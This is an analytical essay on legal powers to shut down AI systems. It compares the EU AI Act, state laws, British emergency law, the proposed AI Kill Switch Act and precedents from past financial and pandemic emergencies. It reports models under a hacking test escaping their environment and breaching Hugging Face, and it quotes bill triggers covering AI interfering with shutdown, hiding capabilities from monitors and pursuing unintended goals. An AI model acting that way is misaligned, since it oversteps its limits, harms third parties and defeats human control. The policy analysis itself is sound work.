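The Center for American Progress had earlier proposed that the National Security Council, which advises the President, write an emergency plan for AI. The plan would describe possible crises, the legal powers available in each and the criteria for acting. With such a plan, lawyers could have argued about section 606(c) or section 215A before anyone needed to use either. There has been some rehearsal since. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which a simulated committee of the council recommended a response to an AI crisis. RAND's work on cyber incidents suggests that rehearsals are needed because the government has so little experience with its existing response procedures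 that nobody knows how well they would work.

### Would a President wait for a statute?

One could object that the law would hardly matter in a real catastrophe. If an AI system were visibly shutting down hospitals and power plants, the President would order it turned off, and the people at the data center would do it without asking which statute applied.

There is also a legal argument for this, based on the President's inherent authority under Article II of the Constitution to protect the country from immediate threats. The Center for American Progress cites that authority and suggests planning for cases in which the President might take military or humanitarian action without Congress's approval to prevent imminent loss of life. Truman lost the steel case on a related argument, but Congress had already provided other ways of dealing with strikes. Congress has provided no procedure for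 stopping an AI system, so an order to stop one might well fall in Jackson's uncertain "zone of twilight".

Colgan and colleagues accept much of this, writing that in a civilizational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal and organizational obstacles. They base their case for a power shutdown on moderate emergencies like the one in their scenario. An agent that has broken into a few hundred organizations and is taking their money is doing serious harm, but it may look like ordinary cybercrime. The company may dispute that its agent is responsible, and the utility's lawyers have time to ask what allows the utility to cut off a paying customer.

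This reply is convincing for utilities and internet carriers, which have no part in the dispute and could face claims from everyone else in the building. It is less convincing for companies with more to fear from the government. Anthropic obeyed a legally doubtful order the evening it arrived, even though it thought the danger was minor. But the Commerce Department had cited a regulation and a statute and had threatened prosecution. An official who phoned the data center in the scenario would have no obvious law to cite, and the operator's lawyer could reasonably advise waiting for a judge.

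## Laws that would give governments power to stop an AI model

An official who wanted a data center to switch off an AI system would have a stronger case if they could cite a statute. The European Union has had an enforceable one since August 2026. California and New York regulate frontier models but give nobody the power to halt one, and Britain would have to rely on general emergency law. A bill in Congress that would create a shutdown power has been in committee since July.

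Five questions help compare these laws: what triggers the power, who decides to use it, what they can order, how soon a court can review the order, and whether anyone rehearses the shutdown.

### The Hugging Face incident

The bill in Congress followed an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing how well its models could hack, and the test prompted them to attempt advanced attacks, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The models escaped the test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI then disclosed that the agent was built on its models, including one it had not yet released.

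OpenAI was running the models itself, so it was better placed to stop them than any official. If it had refused or taken days to decide, could a government have ordered it to act?

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties began. The strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

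The Commission's powers increase in three stages:

1. It can demand documents and other information from the developer.
2. If the information is not enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself and demand access to it, including the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by warning of a specific danger.
3. It can ask the developer to comply with the act, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

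The act calls the third stage a request, but a developer that ignores it can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. The same maximum applies to withholding information or access.

The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious grounds for concern. The act does not repeat that condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

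This procedure was built for disputes that last weeks or months. Officials normally give a developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing a measure, but they can skip this step in urgent cases. The developer can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it. The act does not require anyone to rehearse withdrawing a model.

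The EU AI Act also regulates what companies put on the European market. Withdrawing a model from that market would not stop an American developer from running it in the United States or training the next one, and the act largely leaves out models still in development. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. That gave European officials a reason to ask questions. But they could hardly have recalled the unreleased model, since nobody in Europe could use it yet.

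### California and New York

California's frontier-AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell a public-safety authority within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not give officials the power to order a developer to stop running a model.

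An earlier California bill came closer. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it focused only on the largest and most expensive models, and said smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's disclosure law.

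A governor might do better with a general emergency law. California's law lists cyberterrorism among the causes of a state of emergency, during which the governor may commandeer private property, arguably including servers inside the state. But this legal theory would be improvised, and the Michigan and Wisconsin rulings during the pandemic show how quickly a broad reading of a governor's powers can end up in court.

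### Britain: emergency regulations and the cyber bill

Britain has no AI statute, but in an emergency ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act. One of the act's conditions is a threat of serious damage, which includes disruption of energy supplies, communications or health services, so an AI agent that was shutting down hospitals could easily meet it. Emergency regulations can prohibit activities and allow the government to requisition or destroy property. Ministers could therefore order a British data center to stop running the agent, or take over the machines, without first asking Parliament.

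This power is wider than any that an American official clearly has, but it was not written for AI. Ministers would have to draft the order during the emergency, and data centers would have no duty to prepare for one.

To close this gap, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the Commons, with sponsors from several parties. Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* would let a minister order the shutdown of a data center, or of an AI system running in one, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to a security failure with catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centers would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience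 (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs voted on three other amendments at that stage but not on this one.

In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power, which he called a "vital safety net" (ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government rejected the idea on September 11. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, the reasoning was that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it was still available elsewhere.

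This objection is weak against switching off an agent that is attacking British hospitals from a data center in Slough, which is the kind of case Sobel's amendment covers. It is a good objection to a British ban on a model that runs on American servers.

A week before the rejection, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers were themselves exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. In October the government added a clause to the bill. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions on those that refused. A foreign developer could fall within the bill if a British energy company or data center used its model.

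Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine such a broad power, and that developers might respond by keeping their models out of Britain. Smith cites research finding that 7 percent of model releases came to the UK later than to the United States, or not at all. As Smith describes it, though, the clause is mainly a power to inspect and penalize. It might give ministers better evidence that a model was dangerous, but it would not clearly let them switch the model off the same day.

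The bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on November 24, and the Lords are due to take it up again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill also contains a general power to give directions in the interests of national security. A minister might be able to use this power against a data center hosting a dangerous system, but data centers would have no duty to rehearse for such a direction.

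### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems, cut off users or shut the systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order them to take these steps after a "covered incident". The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

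The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down.
- A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

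Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth, read literally, could cover a scheduling agent that books flights nobody asked for. The bill partly makes up for this by requiring each order to be proportionate to the incident, so the Secretary could hardly shut down a whole model over an incident that minor.

The power would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and to companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. CISA would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days, and then every year.

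The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face breach and the problem that led to the June export controls, but the bill's text fits neither well. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and an unreleased OpenAI model had earned nothing from customers.

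In June, officials feared what people might do with Fable 5, which had not misbehaved on its own. The bill lets the Secretary act only after deciding that an incident "has occurred", so it would have given no clear basis for the June shutdown of Fable 5.

The bill would also not address the scenario in the Brown University white paper, in which a mid-sized company loses control of an agent built on a licensed model. That company would probably earn too little to be covered. The developer would be covered but unable to switch the agent off, and the bill gives the Secretary no power over the data center or the utility.

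If an order did apply, it would take effect at once. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. After a hearing, a company that defied an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. At that rate, defying an order for 18 days, as long as the June controls lasted, could cost $360 million.

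The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, and CISA would publish voluntary standards on how to do it. The bill does not require a drill, so officials would check that a shutdown had worked only after ordering one.

In late November the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post, and he wanted the bill passed before this Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. A competing bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers safety disclosure, audits and incident reports. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding their own requirements in those areas, although one of its sponsors has since proposed keeping stricter state laws.

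The table compares the two laws in force that clearly allow some kind of halt with the two most detailed proposals.

| | EU AI Act | UK Civil Contingencies Act | Sobel's amendment | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force | Not adopted | In committee |
| Trigger | Withdrawal is necessary and appropriate | Threat of serious damage, and urgent need | Security failure involving AI, with catastrophic risk | One of four kinds of incident |
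| Who decides | European Commission | Senior ministers | A minister | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Possible orders | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Almost anything Parliament could enact | Shut down a data center or AI system | Limit or shut down a system |
| Court review | After the decision, no fixed deadline | After the regulations, no fixed deadline | High Court can change or cancel measures taken to enforce the rules | D.C. Circuit, no fixed deadline |
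| Rehearsal | None required | None required for AI shutdowns | Regular exercises | None required |

### Sanders's proposal for a pause

Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders wrote with Representative Greg Casar, Congress itself would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The bill has been stuck in the Senate Commerce Committee since September.

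On December 2, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026) that only a president can formally declare one, so the speech changed no law. Sanders plans to bring the bill back in January, when Democrats will control both houses. It would still need the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Unlike a standby power, a pause would take effect without waiting for an incident or an official's decision. It would leave less room for favoritism, since it would apply to every developer doing the same work. It would also be much more costly, because it would stop companies whose systems had caused no harm. It would not help with an agent already running out of control on a model released before the pause.

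### The case for a standby power

Supporters want officials to have a law written specifically for stopping an AI model. Lieu and Moran say that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models. With a specific statute, companies would know in advance what the government could order, and judges would have a standard for reviewing those orders. The statute would also largely satisfy the major questions doctrine, because Congress would have clearly authorized the kind of order the Secretary gave.

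Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says no law guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. Other industries routinely build in this ability. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point to refineries and chemical plants, where standardized safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. The comparison supports requiring shutdown equipment more than it supports giving an official the power to use it, since the plant's own system normally triggers the shutdown.

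The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. This is weak support for the bill as a whole, because few people would oppose an off switch for a dangerous machine, and the result doesn't show whom voters would trust to use it.

Dario Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model before release if it fails outside testing, whereas Lieu and Moran's bill would mostly make the Secretary wait until something had gone wrong. Amodei also wants safeguards against officials favoring one company over another. His proposal would have covered the government's stated worry in June if independent testers had agreed with it. It also carries a greater risk of error, because officials would be acting on a prediction.

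### The objections, and how drafting could meet them

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still dangerously unclear who would use these powers, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The text of the House bill shows that they are largely right about the last point. The bill's defenders can say that nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might fail. The dissenters in the OSHA case defended the broad words "new hazards" in much the same way.

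Both concerns can be met if the evidence required depends on the severity of the order. An official might need only a credible warning to slow a system down for a day, but might need proof of serious harm, or of an imminent risk of it, to shut the system off for everyone. The House bill directs CISA to consider graduated measures when it writes rules for companies. It does not set a matching scale of evidence for the Secretary's own orders, beyond the word "proportionate".

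Political misuse is a more serious worry because, in the recent Pentagon dispute, Judge Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. Under the House bill, one cabinet secretary would make the decision after consulting two other presidential appointees. The secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill doesn't say how soon. The bill would also exempt any nonpublic information companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. That would protect trade secrets but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials had treated similar companies alike.

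The law would be better if it required technical staff outside the Secretary's office to sign a written finding before any full shutdown. It could also require equal treatment of models with comparable abilities, the subject of Anthropic's main complaint in June, and adopt the seven-day deadline in Sobel's amendment for reporting to the legislature. These changes would not stop a determined president, but they would leave a record for a court to examine.

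In a Cato Institute post, *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londoño (2026) argues that the government's power to penalize AI companies endangers protected speech because it has few clear limits. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) also lists the First Amendment among the main grounds on which companies could challenge AI regulation, and adds that requiring approval for a model may raise due process questions.

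A law is safest from a free-speech challenge if its triggers depend on what a system does, such as breaking into a network, rather than on the opinions it expresses. The House bill mostly follows that rule, but one careless clause would let the Secretary, after a covered incident, order a company to suspend a particular user who posed a risk of violating the company's terms of service. Those terms often restrict lawful speech, including some political uses. Congress could delete the clause without weakening the power to stop a runaway system.

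*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) warns that fear of AI catastrophe could make emergency powers normal before any emergency has happened. There is good reason to worry, because American presidents can renew national emergencies indefinitely. The Cato Institute has proposed that new declarations should expire within about 20 days unless Congress approves them, and that Congress should vote on each yearly renewal. In a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, even a group of scholars who defend a role for emergency measures say that their approach depends on active courts and clear end dates.

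The House bill's most serious omission is an end date for shutdown orders, which would last until the Secretary lifted them or a court struck them down. An expiry rule would hinder officials little in a real emergency, since they mainly need time to secure the machines and find out what happened. Congress could let an order lapse after 14 days, the usual limit on a temporary restraining order, unless a judge extended it. That would also guarantee a prompt hearing, which the bill's 60-day window for petitions does not.

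Some critics think the switch itself would be dangerous. An essay in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, says that mandatory controls could create new weaknesses across digital systems and would confirm European fears that Washington can turn off American technology at will. It also says that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the security argument more dramatically.

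The House bill reduces the first danger by leaving the controls with each company, so there would be no central government control for an attacker to seize. Companies would still have to protect their own controls. A shutdown could also cut off hospitals or utilities that depend on the model, and the bill directs CISA to consider that risk and the use of backup systems. Regular exercises would be the cheapest way to find out which customers could not cope with a shutdown. Of these measures, only Sobel's amendment would require them.

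## When missing authority stopped officials and when it did not

American officials do not yet have a statute written for stopping an AI model, so the best guide to how they would act without one is how officials acted in earlier emergencies. Perhaps they get away with legally doubtful acts more easily when they offer money than when they give orders. Perhaps whether they stretch the law or cite its limits depends on whether they want to act. Or perhaps people obey so quickly that the legal basis hardly matters until the crisis is over.

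An offer here means money, credit or a guarantee that the recipient may decline. A command imposes something on people who have not agreed to it. The table lists the offers first, along with the refusal to lend to Lehman Brothers.

| Case | Law used | From decision to action | Who was harmed and could sue | Time to a court ruling | What the legislature did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1995 | ESF statute | 21 days | Almost no one | None | Set conditions on the loans |
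| Bear Stearns, 2008 | Section 13(3) | Same day | Almost no one | None | Banned single-firm rescues in 2010 |
| Lehman, 2008 | Section 13(3), not used for the parent | No action | Creditors and shareholders, with no obvious claim | None | Let the Treasury buy bank shares; in 2010 barred loans to insolvent firms |
| AIG, 2008 | Section 13(3) | Same day | Shareholders, though the claim proved to be AIG's | Almost 7 years; overturned on standing 2 years later | Banned single-firm rescues in 2010 |
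| Money market guarantee, 2008 | ESF statute | Announced same day, open in 10 days | Possibly banks that lost deposits | None | Covered any losses and banned a repeat |
| Argentina, 2025 | ESF statute | Within weeks | Almost no one | None | Members introduced bills to block it |
| Eviction ban, 2020–21 | Public Health Service Act, section 361 | 27 days; one day for the last renewal | Landlords | 8 months; Supreme Court after almost 12 | Extended it once, then let it end |
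| Employer vaccine rule, 2021–22 | Workplace safety act | 4 months | Employers and states | 3 days after it took effect | Senate voted to disapprove it |
| Health-worker mandate, 2021–23 | Medicare and Medicaid laws | Several months | States and health workers | About 10 weeks after publication | No new law |
| Title 42, 2020–23 | Public Health Service Act, section 362 | Same day | Migrants | 18 months for families; never finally settled | No new law |
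| Wisconsin stay-at-home order, 2020 | State health law | Within days | Residents and businesses; the legislature sued | 7 weeks | Was the plaintiff |
| Michigan orders, 2020 | 1945 emergency law | Within days | Residents and businesses | 5 months after the legislature's consent ran out | Had refused to extend the emergency |
| English lockdown, 2020 | Public health act of 1984 | Announced at once, law in 3 days | Anyone confined | Over 8 months | Approved the regulations |
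| New Zealand lockdown, 2020 | Health Act 1956 | Announced at once, full order in 9 days | Anyone confined | Almost 5 months | Passed a law for the pandemic |
| Supply chain labels, 2026 | Two procurement laws | 4 days | Anthropic | 27 days to a suspension; 6 to 7 months to conflicting rulings | Changed neither law before the rulings |
| Export-control order, 2026 | Export Control Reform Act | Same evening | Anthropic and its customers | None | Members asked for the legal basis and introduced bills |

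### Offers and commands

All ten commands led to lawsuits over their legality, but only one of the five offers did. That offer was the loan to AIG. The company's directors accepted it, but its shareholders sued because they had lost almost four-fifths of the company without a vote on the terms. The case helps to explain the pattern because the people who sued were not the ones who had accepted the offer.

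President Biden's student-debt plan is a clearer exception. It offered borrowers debt relief that few would have refused, yet the Supreme Court blocked it in 2023. Missouri could sue because a state-created loan company stood to lose fees. So an offer is safe from the courts only if it harms nobody else, and good opposing lawyers will look hard for someone it harms.

A condition attached to federal funding can also work like a command. Hospitals could in theory give up Medicare payments rather than require staff vaccination, but most could not have survived without those payments, and the mandate drew lawsuits immediately.

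All ten commands were challenged in court, but that count overstates the difference, since lawsuits are part of what made these commands well known. Not all the challenges succeeded, either. Courts struck down four of the commands, upheld two, gave mixed or conflicting answers on New Zealand's lockdown and the supply chain labels, and never finally ruled on Title 42 or the export-control order.

Congress can also decide in advance who may sue. Under the 2018 supply-chain act, a company that is notified of its exclusion has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic filed five days after its notice. Neither Section 13(3) nor the ESF statute offered anyone a comparable way to sue.

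### Stretching the law and citing its limits

Officials reversed their reading of section 361 overnight in August 2021, when political pressure for an eviction ban had grown but the statute had not changed. Officials also said that Lehman failed because it lacked good collateral, yet three weeks after the failure the Federal Reserve's lawyers were describing its discretion over collateral as extremely broad.

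The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule give two more examples in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009). In late 2008 the White House asked Congress for power to support the carmakers and failed to get it. The Treasury then rescued them with bank bailout money, on the theory that a carmaker that lends to its customers is a "financial institution". Posner and Vermeule think the statute's loose definition allowed this. They are more doubtful about a 2009 plan to have the FDIC insure buyers of bad bank assets for up to $850 billion. The law limited the agency's exposure to $30 billion, but its lawyers reasoned that it could always cover a loss by charging banks higher fees.

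This explanation can fit almost any outcome, because whether officials act or hold back, one can say they did what they wanted. Testing it requires separate evidence of what they wanted. That evidence exists for the eviction ban, because Biden discussed the motives in public, and to a large extent for Lehman, because Ball collected emails and plans. In both cases, the evidence supports the explanation.

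In other cases, officials did not go ahead without Congress. In 1940, Roosevelt wanted to send Britain patrol boats as well as destroyers, but he dropped the boats when the Attorney General said Congress had forbidden sending them. In 1989, the Treasury considered lending to Poland from the Exchange Stabilization Fund but went to Congress instead.

The purchase of bank shares in 2008 is harder to classify. Congress gave the Treasury the power to buy them on October 3, and on October 14 the Treasury announced that it would buy $250 billion worth. The Treasury probably needed the power, since it used it within eleven days. But officials had asked Congress for money to buy mortgage assets, and turned to shares when that plan began to look inadequate, so the missing power may not have held them back for long.

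Officials' wishes explain a good deal about whether they act when a statute is vague, but much less when there is no statute or no money.

### Obeying first and arguing later

The overnight renewal of the eviction ban lasted longer than the employer vaccine rule, which gave opponents four months to prepare. AIG's directors had about two hours to consider the government's terms, and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to respond to the export-control letter. People with so little time usually obey, so a measure can have most of its effect before a judge reviews it.

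Companies do not always obey, though. In February, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for a permanent concession, despite a short deadline and heavy threats. In June, it gave in to the Commerce Department, which had threatened prosecution and wanted a shutdown that negotiation could shorten.

Even a company that sues promptly may remain subject to the measure for months. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" during the case. But the judges left the label in force and did not rule on it for another five months.

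When the legal basis finally does matter, it tends to affect people other than the officials who acted. AIG's shareholders waited almost nine years and won nothing, and New Zealanders got a declaration about nine days that were long past. The officials faced few consequences. The CDC's mistake did hurt the workplace safety agency, because the Supreme Court used the eviction ruling against that agency five months later.

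### Does law restrain officials, or only politics?

Posner and Vermeule argue that in an emergency, politics restrains the executive and law hardly does. They draw on Carl Schmitt, a Weimar-era German jurist who thought that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a modern crisis. In their account, Congress seldom acts before a crisis, so officials begin with old or vague statutes. Once the danger is visible, doing nothing becomes politically impossible. Only the executive has a plan ready, and legislators fear the blame for blocking it, so they bargain over details and grant most of what it asks. Courts see the measure after it has worked or failed. Judges know less about it than the officials do, and they don't want to be seen undoing it.

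On this account, presidents' power depends on how far the public trusts them. Posner and Vermeule use this to explain why the Bush administration defied several statutes after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but deferred to Congress in 2008, after losing much of its popularity and credibility.

In the first days of most emergencies, officials can act on doubtful legal authority without being stopped. Title 42 and the June 2026 export order both rested on questionable readings of old powers, and neither Congress nor a court stopped them.

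Posner and Vermeule say their theory would be wrong if, for example, Congress had passed a law after 2001 restricting the President's power in future security emergencies. If the same test applies to finance, the theory fails it. The bailout law of October 2008 barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds again, and in 2010 Congress banned the Federal Reserve from rescuing single firms. Congress suspended the ban on guarantees in March 2020, as soon as the next emergency arrived, which fits the theory. But it kept the ban on single-firm rescues through the emergencies of 2020 and 2023.

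Court rulings are a bigger problem for the theory. In 2009, before any judge had ruled on the financial rescues, Posner and Vermeule expected judges to defer. They thought a court might accept the AIG loan under the *Chevron* doctrine, which favored an agency's reasonable reading of its own statute until the Supreme Court abandoned it in 2024. They also saw that the loan was vulnerable to what became the major questions doctrine. No court applied that doctrine to AIG, but the CDC and the workplace safety agency both lost cases because of it while the public-health emergency was still in force.

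Their theory does allow judges to reassert themselves as fear fades, and those two rulings came 17 and 22 months into the pandemic. It fits Wisconsin less well, because the state supreme court there ended a stay-at-home order after seven weeks.

*Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, a review of a later book by the same two professors, opens on September 25, 2008, when Treasury Secretary Paulson and Ben Bernanke told congressional leaders and both presidential candidates that they had reached the limits of the Federal Reserve's legal authority. The meeting broke up in disorder, and Paulson went down on one knee to ask House Speaker Nancy Pelosi for help. If the law did not restrain officials, he would have had no reason to beg. But Paulson needed $700 billion, and officials find it much harder to come up with money on their own than to come up with a new reading of a statute.

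Philip Wallach, the Brookings scholar who defended part of the Federal Reserve's account of Lehman, gives law a larger role. In an essay for Law & Liberty, he argues that the public may see a legal act as illegitimate or an illegal one as legitimate. People may accept a legally doubtful act because it seems necessary, because they trust their leaders, or because they can hold them to account in some other way. Officials still try to keep within a plausible reading of the law, because an act that looks lawless uses up public trust. Wallach interprets the Lehman decision this way.

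He calls the result "adhocracy", a string of improvised responses with no clear principle behind them. The New Rambler's *Crisis Lawyering*, a review of his book on the crisis, notes that he accepts much of the skeptics' description, in which officials "cobbled together authorities where they could find them". But he does not think this produced a leader who claimed to speak for the whole people.

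The trust that held the government's AIG shares fits Wallach's view well, because officials set it up before anybody had threatened to sue. The June 2026 letter fits too. Because it relied on export law, it shut out Anthropic's own foreign researchers but left the company free to keep training the models, and a lawyer designing a safety order from scratch would have been unlikely to choose either effect.

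Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic is evidence against Wallach's view that officials are anxious to look lawful. Hegseth announced the ban even though no statute allowed it, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for its measures "slim". Officials with that concern would probably have compiled a fuller one. Biden was not much more careful about looking lawful, since he predicted in public that the renewed eviction ban would probably lose in court.

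Wallach also thinks improvisation becomes harder to excuse as a crisis goes on. He finds it understandable in the rescue of Bear Stearns, less so six months later, and still less under President Obama, when the government hurried Chrysler and General Motors through bankruptcy on terms that favored the autoworkers' union. He says the later measures caused little backlash because they mostly hurt people the public had little sympathy for. The same reason may help explain why Title 42, whose burden fell on migrants, lasted 38 months.

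Posner's later essay on the Federal Reserve's powers argues that the law did obstruct the response in 2008. This counts against his earlier article with Vermeule, but the evidence for it is good. Missing powers led to the roundabout design of Maiden Lane and kept the government from putting capital into banks until October. Lehman is the weakest example of legal obstruction, because the record suggests that officials gave up on a loan before anyone had established that it was illegal. Bear and AIG also got their money within a day, so in those cases the law changed the form of the rescue more than its timing.

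Of the three views, Wallach's fits the 2008 rescues best, because lawyers worked hard on legal form even though no judge was involved. Posner and Vermeule are most convincing about the opening days of a crisis and least convincing about commands, because people with something to lose can challenge those in court.

### What legislatures do afterwards

Legislatures rarely undo an emergency measure while it is in effect. More often they approve it, attach conditions or replace its legal basis. In October 2008 Congress used a single law to accept the money market guarantee, forbid any future one and give the Treasury a much larger power.

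The checks that come with a new power are often weaker than they look. The Treasury Secretary was one of the five members of a body that Congress created in 2008 to oversee the Treasury's bailout. Congress could also block the second $350 billion of the bailout, but only by passing a resolution that the President could veto. In January 2009 the Senate voted 52 to 42 against blocking the money. Expiry dates are somewhat stronger checks, because those who want to keep a power must act to renew it, but they don't guarantee that the power will end. When 16 provisions of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law of 2001, were due to lapse, Congress made 14 of them permanent.

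The crisis managers of 2008 complain that Congress went too far in the other direction. Alvarez and colleagues argue that emergency powers must either change with the financial system or be broad enough to cover unforeseen changes. Most of the laws available in 2008 dated from times when panics began with depositors lining up at banks. By 2007 much of the country's credit came from repo markets and money market funds, which those laws barely covered. They add that a government need not use a power it has, and that getting one in the middle of a crisis usually takes too long and costs more.

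The bailout law showed that having to seek new authority can delay a response. But when officials already have broad powers, they may use them for purposes that nobody voted for. They used a fund created to defend the dollar to insure American savers, and a 1977 law on dealings with foreigners to impose tariffs on most of the world.

Later events mostly support Congress's decision to narrow emergency powers. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC managed the emergencies of March 2020 and March 2023 with their narrower powers, and in 2020 Congress restored the guarantee power within weeks. But neither episode involved the sudden collapse of a large nonbank firm, the case that worries the crisis managers most.

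When Congress grants a broad power to give orders, the people who receive them can ask a court to enforce the power's limits. Hardly anyone can do that when the power is to lend or guarantee, so the statute's wording and expiry date are almost the only limits. Congress therefore had good reason to be strict about rescues.

### Actions that left no record

Lehman is the only case in the table in which officials did nothing, which makes the law look like a weaker constraint than it probably is. Officials who stretch a statute leave an order, a press release and perhaps a lawsuit, but there may be no record of the times a lawyer said no in a meeting and everyone moved on to the next idea.

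The known refusals came to light mostly by accident. Jackson mentioned the patrol boats in a footnote twelve years later. The loan to Poland appears in a Justice Department opinion because the department needed to explain why Mexico was different. The planning for Lehman became public because the firm's failure was so disastrous that Congress and a bankruptcy court both investigated it, and Ball would have had little to search if the failure had been smaller.

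There is also an error in the opposite direction. Officials who did not want to act have a reason to say publicly that the law prevented them, so public refusals are probably more likely to be excuses than refusals that stay private. Nobody can say how far the two errors cancel out.

Requests to Congress are a partial remedy, because they leave a dated record of what officials wanted and thought they lacked. Clinton asked for loan guarantees for Mexico 19 days before turning to the Exchange Stabilization Fund, and the White House asked for help for the carmakers before the Treasury decided it already had the money. In both cases officials first treated the power as missing, and found it only after Congress had failed to provide it. A count based only on requests would therefore include two gaps in the law that would not appear in a count based only on actions.
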